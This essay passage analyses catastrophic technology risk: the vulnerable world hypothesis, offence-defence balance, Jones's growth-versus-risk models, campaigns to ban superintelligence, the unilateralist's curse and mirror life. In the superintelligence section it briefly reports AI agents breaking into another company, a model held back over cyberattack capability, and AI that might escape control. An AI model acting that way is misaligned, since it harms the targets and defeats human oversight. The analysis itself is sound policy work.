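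People now produce energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so production would have to increase 5,000-fold to cause this warming. That is a little over twelve doublings, which would take about twelve years if production doubled every year. No single power station would do noticeable damage. Limits on carbon emissions would not help, because the warming comes from the heat itself.

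Neither list gives a clear example of a hidden catastrophic risk, which is unsurprising because a risk is no longer completely hidden once someone has listed it.

### Harm without mass death

Bostrom measures devastation by deaths and lost output. A government could use perfect surveillance to stay in power forever without meeting his threshold, as long as its population and economy kept growing. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, concerned with extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could cover such a regime. But his four types describe ways of causing destruction, so they don't help much in deciding who may use a technology such as a lie detector.

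MacAskill and Moorhouse use a broader test. It covers developments whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate, painless extinction and a civilisation of perfectly moral people who cooperate. The test counts bad values and losses of freedom as well as deaths, but people disagree about which values are bad, whereas they mostly agree that a billion deaths would be.

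Surveillance and lie detection can help a government find both dissenters and people preparing a biological attack. A country might adopt them to reduce the danger of easy mass destruction and become a dictatorship as a result. Extremely powerful persuasion, which Finnveden lists, could let a small group take control of a democracy without breaking any election law. It could also increase the share of people willing to misuse other technologies.

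*Commitment technology* would let people or countries bind themselves in ways they could not later undo. Two governments could program their automated armies to obey a treaty, and the agreement might then last even if both came to regret it. A country could also irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack, even if that would hurt its own people. Finnveden points out that in traditional game theory, whoever commits to something crazy first gains an advantage, because the opponent then has to give way. This incentive to move first resembles that of a safe first strike, except that the first move is a threat. If both sides commit before either notices the other's commitment, they may be unable to avoid a war that neither wants. Finnveden proposes studying the norm of never doing something specifically because someone else doesn't want it.

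Technology that shapes preferences raises a similar problem within a person or a family. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a religious believer who alters their brain to make losing their faith much less likely, then does the same to their children. A rule based on consent could allow the first change and forbid the second, but even the adult might be making a choice they could never reconsider.

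Much of the potential harm from creating digital minds would be to the minds themselves. Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, and companies would have reasons to mislead the public about whether their systems have feelings. Customers may want companions that seem to have them, while owners of AI workers may prefer systems that deny having any. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible outcome to factory farming, in which people kill over 70 billion chickens a year. If digital minds can suffer, running billions of them in bad conditions could do enormous harm while economic statistics showed only growth.

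Self-replicating space probes could determine who owns most of the universe. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute, and the probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. They also think a settled star system would be comparatively easy to defend. The first to arrive might therefore keep it indefinitely, which encourages a race to settle.

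### Offence and defence

For most weapons, though, wide access is safer when defenders have the advantage. The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. One common measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, defenders have a large advantage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. One of their models concerns software. Suppose a program has N flaws, an attacker finds A of them, and a defender independently finds and repairs D. The number of flaws the attacker can still use is, on average,

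A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable ones on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds eight, the attacker has 1.6 again, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later it helps the defender, who eventually repairs nearly all of them.

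They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a weak point must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every weak point. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. And the attack as a whole must at least partly succeed if and only if it succeeds at one or more points.

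Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each missile faces one interceptor with a 90% chance of stopping it, then on average one missile gets through out of ten, and a hundred get through out of a thousand. An industrial explosion that multiplied both attack and defence by a hundred would therefore make the target much less safe.

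The case of drone swarms is less clear. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that drones may favour attackers, citing Garfinkel and Dafoe, who are more cautious. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger swarms to help attackers at first, but think defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because defensive drones can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn. They call this outcome "plausible but far from certain".

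Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to later work. Under their conditions, a defender would have to protect nearly everyone, because a gap in one place can let an infection spread to others. This may be possible with enough germ-killing lamps, protective equipment and early detection, all of which MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, but no country has come close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The outlook is worse still for nuclear weapons. Finnveden says he does not know what technology could provide a cheap and convenient defence against a nearby nuclear explosion.

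Whether governments can let almost anyone use a technology depends heavily on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing software code, for example, can help defenders more, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers can repair the ones that outsiders find. But an army gains little by publishing a map of its minefields. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes this contrast, which it takes from the legal scholar Peter Swire.

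In biology, wide access to AI may be unsafe even if responsible organisations have better AI than everyone else. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that even a very capable model may struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Governments would then have to limit access, however good the best defensive tools were.

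Even a favourable balance protects only people who use the defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the encouraging result for software assumes that companies invest in security. If an attacker finds all ten flaws and a small hospital repairs only two, the attacker can still exploit the other eight.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of conflict between states in which countries do best when defenders have a large advantage. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they have to keep large armies and still fight large wars. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. The model assumes that states weigh costs, so it gives little reason to expect limited harm from a person who wants to kill as many people as possible.

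*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that technologies have no fixed balance of their own, since the result depends on strategy and politics. Missile defence fits this argument, because it protects one country but may frighten another into attacking. The post allows that AI and especially biotechnology are partial exceptions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, because the aim should be to help defenders either way. That is sensible advice for research funders, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a technology on general sale still needs to know which side it favours.

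### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that many people in the technology world believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes or computers, but he had not seen data showing such a trend for any of these.

He added two remarks that support his scepticism. The writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could not kill more people than a lone person could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, had plotted an index of weapons' lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in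 the damage small actors can do. One reader of the post objected that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build.

The lack of a trend is evidence that technologies that make mass destruction easy are rare. Two centuries of chemistry, aviation and microbiology might have given individuals far more destructive power, but apparently they did not. This doesn't show that no such technology exists, because the record would look the same until someone discovered one. A technology explosion would also bring many more discoveries in a short time, and so more chances of finding one.

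Data on war deaths would not settle the matter either. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend, but points out that they do not measure the offence-defence balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. Hanson's objection concerns small groups, so it does not apply to states, whose destructive power has grown enormously.

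Hanson's other main worry is that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against changing a law because of one extreme case, and he thinks it may be just as unwise to base policy on unlikely catastrophes. We can imagine disasters that more government would prevent and others that it would cause, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger policing and global governance, because they are already well known. Hanson replies that there may be new disadvantages to discover, just as there may be new advantages.

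Hanson also suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and mentions the official response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology as a case worth studying. If he is right, a technology explosion would make this weakness matter more. He recommends improving the ability to govern before using it more.

### Mapping inventions and studying attackers

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts much of Bostrom's argument but objects to treating invention as a random draw. Technologies depend on one another, so he thinks researchers could map the possible ones, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and find the catastrophic ones (Bostrom's "black balls") before anyone invents them. He compares this to car repair, where the owner may see thousands of mysterious parts but a mechanic knows roughly how they fit together and which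 ones tend to fail.

Bostrom partly anticipates this when he suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, or strings that connect some of them. Methods also exist for part of the work, such as *exploratory engineering*, in which researchers ask which devices are compatible with known physics even if nobody can build them yet. Ćirković admits that a complete map may seem impossibly complicated, but replies that experts have often called things impossible that later proved routine. That does not show that this task is feasible, and a mechanic has the advantage of working on cars that already exist. A detailed map would also recreate Szilard's problem, since anyone who could read it would know where to find the most dangerous inventions.

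Ćirković's second proposal is to study the people who would misuse these technologies and reduce their number. He believes totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them, and calls this the *Ye Wenjie effect* after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a young astrophysicist during China's Cultural Revolution who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Apart from the novel, Ćirković relies mainly on scholarship about totalitarian movements and gives no data on actual attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, which Bostrom says sought both nuclear and biological weapons, developed in democratic Japan.

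Reducing the number of potential attackers may also help less than it seems. Halving the apocalyptic residual would halve the expected number of attacks, but Bostrom estimates that it would cut the risk of devastation from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%. This is because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation, and he treats one, ten, a hundred and a thousand as about equally likely. Halving the residual then helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. With the 8,200 people in the table, the reduction in risk would be log 2 divided by log 8,200, or about 8%.

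Misuse is easier to prevent while a technology is new and only a few specialists can use it. Bostrom thinks closer screening of applicants to the relevant laboratories could make a real difference in those first years. Ćirković's warning about totalitarianism applies to any attempt to extend such checks to everyone, because heavy surveillance could radicalise more people and so create more attackers.

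## Would politics really turn to these decisions?

Finnveden gave no argument for expecting politics to focus more on which technologies people may use, but there are some possible reasons to expect it. An intelligence explosion could produce many more inventions to decide on each year. It could also make material needs easier to meet, so politicians would have less reason to focus on economic growth. And people who are already rich might care less about getting richer and more about staying alive.

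### More inventions and fewer shortages

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists technologies from the past hundred years, including the atomic bomb, oral contraceptives, genetically modified crops, fracking and social media. All of these caused political disputes somewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the same century of developments had been compressed into a decade, only about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of a bomb. Legislators would have had to deal with the contraceptive pill, nuclear power and modified crops within a few years of one another.

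But more decisions don't have to mean more political debate. Regulators already approve dozens of new medicines a year, and hardly any voters notice. A government facing ten times as many inventions might send nearly all of them to agencies and leave politicians to argue about a handful.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also list the political and philosophical developments of the same century, including fascism, state communism, decolonisation, feminism and universal human rights. Most of these were about who holds power and who has which rights. New technology contributed to some of them, but even in the century of the atomic bomb, much of politics was about other issues. A century of change in ten years could bring just as many conflicts over power and rights.

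The second part of the argument relies on abundance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think technology could give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. Finnveden's claim covered only people who already exist, which matters because a fast-growing population, especially one with digital minds, could use up any surplus.

American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, yet American elections are still largely about prices, jobs and taxes. People seem to raise their idea of what they need as they get richer. Another tenfold rise might turn politics to decisions about dangerous technologies, but the past rise gives little reason to expect it.

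### Why richer people might value safety more

The economist Charles Jones has made the best case for the third part. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he asked how growth theory changes when some technologies save lives and others threaten them. He found that under standard assumptions the value of life may rise faster than consumption. A society that got richer would then choose to grow more slowly than it could, for the sake of safety.

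The model gives a person who consumes an amount c each year a yearly utility of

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. An extra dollar adds c^(−γ) to utility, so with γ = 2, someone ten times richer gets a hundredth as much from it.

To express the value of a year of life in years of consumption, divide u(c) by c times the value of an extra dollar. This gives

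v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

When γ is exactly 1, both formulas become ū + log c.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and consumption at around $40,000 a person, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If today's consumption is set to 1 and γ = 2, the formula is v = ū·c − 1, so ū must be 7. If consumption then rises tenfold, v rises to 69. The value people place on a year of life rises 115-fold, from $240,000 (6 × $40,000) to $27.6 million (69 × $400,000).

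This changes which risks are worth taking. In the model, a lasting 1% gain in consumption is worth a one-time risk of death only if the risk is smaller than 1% divided by v. Today v is 6, so the limit is 1 in 600. The table gives the limit after consumption has risen tenfold, for different values of γ and with the same starting v in every row.

| γ | Value of a year of life after a tenfold rise, in years of consumption | Largest risk of death worth taking for 1% more consumption |
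|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1 in 330 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 1 in 830 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 2 | 69 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 3 | 650 | 1 in 65,000 |

At γ = 1, a 1% gain in consumption adds the same utility however rich a person is, while the utility of being alive grows slowly with consumption, so people become only a little more careful as they get richer. Below 1, a 1% gain is worth more to a rich person than to a poor one, and people would accept larger risks as they got richer. The third part of the argument therefore holds only if γ is well above 1.

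Surveys suggest it may not be. Researchers in many countries have asked people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Masterman and Viscusi's *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2018) combined these studies and found that when income is 1% higher, the value people put on a life is about 1% higher on average. After controlling for other differences between the studies, the increase was 0.65 to 0.80%, and about 0.55% for more affluent countries.

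In Jones's formula, the corresponding figure is γ + 1/v, or about 2.17% today if γ is 2. Taken at face value, the survey results put γ between 0.4 and 0.9, near the top of the table. Richer people would then spend more money on safety, but not a larger share of what they have.

These surveys are far from decisive. They rely on answers about hypothetical payments, the countries they compare differ in much more than income, and no country has anything like ten times America's present consumption. Macroeconomists also usually use γ values of 1 or more. Still, the most direct evidence points against a strong effect, and it would be a mistake to treat γ = 2 as a known fact about voters.

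### Growth against extinction

Jones later applied the same formula to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the paper's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He chose the high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he says the 1% is completely made up. Running the AI is worthwhile until v reaches 10, which is the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk.

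With γ = 1, consumption must grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is about one in three. With γ = 2, consumption must grow by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the limit for v falls to 5, which is below today's value of 6, so nobody should run the AI at all.

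In a second model, people face the danger once, at the start, and then get growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. The table shows the largest extinction risk that Jones finds worth accepting.

| γ | Faster growth | Faster growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, utility today is 6 and can never exceed ū, which is 7, so even infinite consumption would make each year of life only a sixth better. The gain from extra years of life has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people who value their lives highly would take a large gamble to get that.

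A richer public might therefore be very cautious about a technology that only makes goods cheaper, but demand quick approval of a risky one that cures cancer. This fits Finnveden's claim better than general caution would, because people would have to judge technologies one by one. Jones's earlier paper similarly allowed for redirecting innovation towards saving lives as well as slowing growth.

Stopping technological development can also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that much of this literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, further development can reduce the danger by producing a protection sooner or by making people rich enough to pay for one. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. So voters who cared only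 about survival could still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down.

All of this describes what a well-informed planner would choose for everyone. Actual politics can be very different. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of national output each year on reducing the danger from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. No government spends anywhere near that. People can go a long time without voting on a risk they have good reasons to care about.

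Modeling the choice as a single planner's also leaves out disagreement between rich and poor. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and should accept up to a 1 in 250 risk of death for 1% more consumption. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 1 in 1,300. A rich country might therefore want to ban a technology that a poor one reasonably wants to use, and voters within a country could disagree in the same way. That would make these decisions more political and harder to agree on.

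### What else could dominate politics

Rivalry between states could keep growth valuable however rich people become. Extra consumption loses its value because a person can only enjoy so much, but a government judges its military strength against its rivals', so no fixed level is enough. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one accepts a technology that raises its growth to 10% a year while the other refuses it and grows at 2%. After a decade, the first economy would be more than twice as large. If an industrial explosion let output double every year, the gap would be far larger.

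A country that forgoes a technology may therefore lose ground to those that do not, and may eventually be too weak for its objections to matter. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former British minister, grants that military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from superintelligence. But he argues that they would also risk losing control of their own military systems, which is in no country's interest. This is a good reason to avoid a technology that its owner can't control, but it doesn't apply to one that works as intended, such as a missile defence.

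Rivalry might instead keep technology on the agenda but put security officials in charge of it, and they would first ask what the other side has. Parliaments and voters would then have less say in the decision, even if it mattered more than anything else the government did.

Worries about wages could draw more attention away from these decisions. Finnveden mentions a transition from an economy where people earn money through work to one where almost all income goes to those who control capital. Average consumption could rise tenfold while people who owned nothing became poorer. The argument that rich people care more about safety would not apply to them. If their consumption halved, then under the formula with γ = 2, they would accept more than twice as much risk for the same percentage gain. They would probably care most about taxes, ownership and public payments, and they might resent a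 ban that kept a useful product expensive.

Disputes over digital minds could also crowd out other questions. Finnveden suggests asking AI companies what they will do if their systems turn out to care about politics and deserve political rights. A country would have to settle who may vote before it could hold a legitimate vote on anything else, and earlier struggles over the right to vote lasted for generations.

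Many of these disputes, like the one over copying digital voters, would partly concern technology. A tax on robots is about distribution, but it also affects how many robots people use. If every such dispute counts, Finnveden's expectation is almost impossible to refute. A narrower and more interesting version is that politicians would spend a much larger share of their time deciding whether people may use particular inventions, and for what. That could prove false, especially if the new wealth went to very few people.

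### The campaign against superintelligence

So far, the nearest thing to such politics is the campaign to ban superintelligence. In October 2025, a group of AI scientists, Nobel Prize winners, religious leaders and politicians called for a prohibition on developing it. According to Hunt, they wanted work to stop until there was scientific consensus that it could continue safely and controllably, with strong public support. Signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Since people who agree on very little else signed the call, disputes over technology may not follow the usual party lines.

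Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a treaty in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wrote that nobody knows how to keep control of AI systems vastly more capable than people, and that a scientist who solved the problem could not stop another company or country from going ahead without the solution. He also thought governments had to act soon, because better algorithms and chips might make superintelligence cheap enough for small groups to build. By his count, more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had called for binding limits, up to a ban.

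Political activity increased in September. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and said that people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban. Three days after Coxon's warning, over 70 parliamentarians asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt ControlAI's bill. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation for a ban, and Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

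Miotti is trying to build momentum, which gives him an incentive to present these events as a wave. The 70 members who asked the Prime Minister to adopt the bill are about one in twenty of the roughly 1,400 in the two Houses of Parliament. Their request suggests that the government had not adopted it, and British bills without government support rarely become law. Announcing legislation in Congress is easier still.

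Signatures are even weaker evidence about voters. A poll could easily find a large majority for banning superintelligence among people who seldom think about it. To learn whether the subject could dominate an election, a pollster would have to ask people to rank it against prices, health care and immigration.

The campaign also differs from the politics that Finnveden described. It concerns AI itself, and a successful ban might prevent the technology explosion that was supposed to produce all the other decisions. It also did not grow out of abundance. Miotti attributes the new attention to Coxon's warning, which followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. This suggests that frightening events can put a technology on the political agenda without anyone becoming richer first, but it is not evidence that wealth would do so. Attention caused by a scare may also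 fade when the news changes.

A less famous episode comes closer to deciding who may use a technology. Miotti's article in Persuasion describes how Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks, then released a weaker version, Fable 5. The Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. The government used an executive power meant for trade to decide who could use an existing product, with no election or public debate about who should be allowed to. Governments could make many later decisions in the same way.

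### Objections to a ban

Some opponents of a ban also want to slow AI development. According to Miotti, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI responded to the events of September by calling for "pacing" it. He thinks this would only postpone extinction. But a delay could be useful if it gave researchers time to solve the control problem or governments time to prepare, so the disagreement depends largely on whether the control problem can be solved.

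Others think the alarm is unwarranted. In a reply to Miotti that Persuasion also published, a veteran of the computer industry argues that AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. AI could help design deadly viruses, but also vaccines against them, perhaps even a universal one. It might also help with asteroids, climate change and the collapse of supply chains. A ban on the most capable systems would block these uses along with the dangerous ones.

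This is a real drawback, and campaigners who promise to leave ordinary AI alone have to explain where useful AI ends and superintelligence begins. But listing good uses next to bad ones doesn't show that the good offset the bad, because a new virus could spread long before enough people were vaccinated.

Another objection in the reply is that intelligence is not a single quantity on which machines could overtake people. Someone can be good with words and poor with music, and passing a bar exam does not make a machine a competent lawyer. But to be dangerous, a system would need only the particular abilities that let it escape control and overpower its opponents. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone drafting a law. Miotti defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Officials could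 hardly test for that last ability by waiting for a system to show it, so a workable ban would need some earlier sign.

The author also rejects the idea that AI systems will spontaneously develop their own goals, and argues that self-improvement cannot run away. Programs have helped to write other programs since the first programming languages, and almost every process of improvement eventually reaches a limit. Diminishing returns could stall an intelligence explosion, but the limit could be high enough that AI becomes far more capable than people before reaching it.

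Even so, this critic calls for independent experts who can monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful AI systems, and for a clear international statement that using AI to design deadly viruses is unacceptable. The second proposal is a purpose-based rule, since it would forbid one use of the technology but permit the technology itself, which Miotti wants to forbid because of what it is.

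## Can a dangerous technology be kept from being built?

The most cautious rule for a dangerous technology is relinquishment, which means never developing it. Governments would then not need to separate good uses from bad ones. But relinquishment works only if everyone who could build the technology holds back, and there are some general reasons to doubt they would.

### Why restraint might fail

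Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture* is one reason to doubt that a dangerous technology can be kept from being built indefinitely. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of technologies that were built long after they were first imagined. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight with a rotating screw, and helicopters flew a few centuries later. Charles Babbage planned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it.

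These examples are weak evidence because the list includes only things that somebody built and leaves out ideas that nobody took up. The conjecture also sets no date, and Sandberg points out that some inventions, such as semaphore, appeared long after they became possible. A delay of two centuries would be consistent with the conjecture and could be well worth having if people used the time to find a defence.

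Secrecy also makes a ban hard to maintain. In Bostrom's story of the easy atomic bomb, the American government might try to ban nuclear physics, but it could not tell the courts or the public why. Physicists who had lost their jobs would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. One of them might publish it because he thought the ban was wrong. In reality, the government started the Manhattan Project instead. Many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Germany would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and ruinously expensive, though giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research can make sense.

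Races make restraint harder still. Suppose two equally good laboratories compete to finish an invention, and safety tests take time. A laboratory that skips the tests always beats one that does them, but then there is a 20% chance of a disaster that hurts both and leaves nobody with the prize. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, a laboratory can expect the following on average:

| What the laboratories do | If a disaster costs each of them 1 | If a disaster costs each of them 5 |
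|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It skips the tests, its rival doesn't | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| It tests, its rival doesn't | −0.2 | −1 |
| Both skip the tests | 0.2 | −0.6 |

With the smaller disaster, each laboratory does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and expect 0.2 each, when they could have had 0.5 each if both had tested. This is a *race to the bottom*. With the larger disaster, a laboratory does best to test if it expects its rival to test, but it should still skip the tests if it expects its rival to skip them. The prospect of a terrible enough disaster can therefore make restraint possible between rivals who trust each other.

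They also have to agree about the risk. If one laboratory wrongly put the chance of the larger disaster at 2%, it would expect 0.88 from skipping the tests and would go ahead.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described a more general form of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several actors could each carry out a project alone. None wants to do harm, but each may misjudge whether the project is safe. If they all act on their own judgement, the project goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic actor approves, and that actor is the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

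Suppose the project is in fact dangerous, and each of n independent actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 actors each independently have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one makes an error is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To lower that to 5%, each actor's chance of error would have to fall to about 1 in 390.

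In practice, the actors' judgements are correlated, since they read the same papers and talk to each other. A simple model assumes that with probability c they all share one judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two of them is then c.

| Actors | Independent judgements | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 7% |
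| 20 | 64% | 35% | 11% |
| 100 | 99% | 52% | 14% |

Correlation helps here because the actors make fewer separate mistakes, though many of them make the same mistake at once. That may not matter if a technology's first release does all the damage, but it would be worse if each additional user adds to the harm.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that actors should give weight to one another's judgments, for instance by going ahead only if most of them approve. If 20 independent actors voted, the chance that a majority would wrongly judge the project safe is less than one in a billion. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would rise to 2.5%, because a vote can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

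The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of 20 actors can block a project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, they will block 64% of safe projects. If every country could veto every invention, the world would lose many useful ones.

### What people have given up before

AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for *resisted technological temptations*, technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but didn't, or pursued much less than they could have. Its cases include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test vaccines. These cases suggest that a technology's usefulness alone doesn't guarantee that somebody will pursue it. But they are less informative about inventions that could cause a catastrophe from a single laboratory, because countries that refused nuclear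 power still got the benefits of refusing even though many others built power stations.

Sandberg compares a range of bans and finds that none was completely effective, but that they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hard-to-monitor places, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because software is easy to copy and send. Bans on human reproductive cloning appear to have succeeded simply because hardly anyone wants it.

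The members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The superpowers were only moderately tempted to build them because they already had nuclear weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

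Sandberg thinks that the strong taboo and general political agreement against biological weapons appear to be reducing their spread. The restraint seems to have held for most countries but failed for about twenty years in one of the most powerful. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which made violating it much easier. A treaty like that may be much better than nothing for ordinary weapons, but it would be far from good enough for a technology that could ruin the world if one secret attempt to build it succeeded.

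*Blinding lasers.* In October 1995, governments agreed on a protocol banning the use of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and it came into force in 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross said production had appeared imminent, and called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before anyone had used it in battle. The ban has largely held, though Sandberg notes that armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly get round it. The temptation to build blinding lasers was low because armies have plenty of other ways to stop a soldier. The ban is a good example of governments acting early, but it is weak evidence of whether they would give up something that could decide a war.

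*Heritable genome editing.* A person whose genes were edited as an embryo can pass the changes to their descendants. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make children from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries already prohibited it, but there was no global treaty. Researchers were still tempted, because the work could make them famous and might prevent some diseases, although parents can often avoid passing on a genetic disease by other means, such as choosing among embryos.

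In November 2018, He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had tried to edit to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but not made them public. This is close to a textbook case of the unilateralist's curse, as he seems to have believed that he was doing good, and the disapproval of almost everybody else in his field did not stop him. The harm was limited to a few children and their families, so other people could still be protected afterwards, and the condemnation probably discouraged others from trying the same thing.

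### Mirror life

The best recent test of relinquishment concerns *mirror life*, which doesn't exist yet. Proteins, DNA and many other biological molecules could come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Known life almost always uses the same form of each. Mirror life would be made entirely from the opposite forms, and the most plausible first example is a bacterium.

Immune systems, natural predators and most antibiotics work by fitting the shapes of ordinary molecules, so they might not work against mirror bacteria. The two main dangers, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), are that the bacteria might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and that they might spread through the environment like an invasive species. WHO also explains that ordinary evolution could not produce mirror life, because it cannot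 reverse all of an organism's molecules in small steps. Mirror life will therefore presumably never exist unless someone builds it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not pose extraordinary dangers. A 299-page technical report supported the warning. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the scientists included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies.

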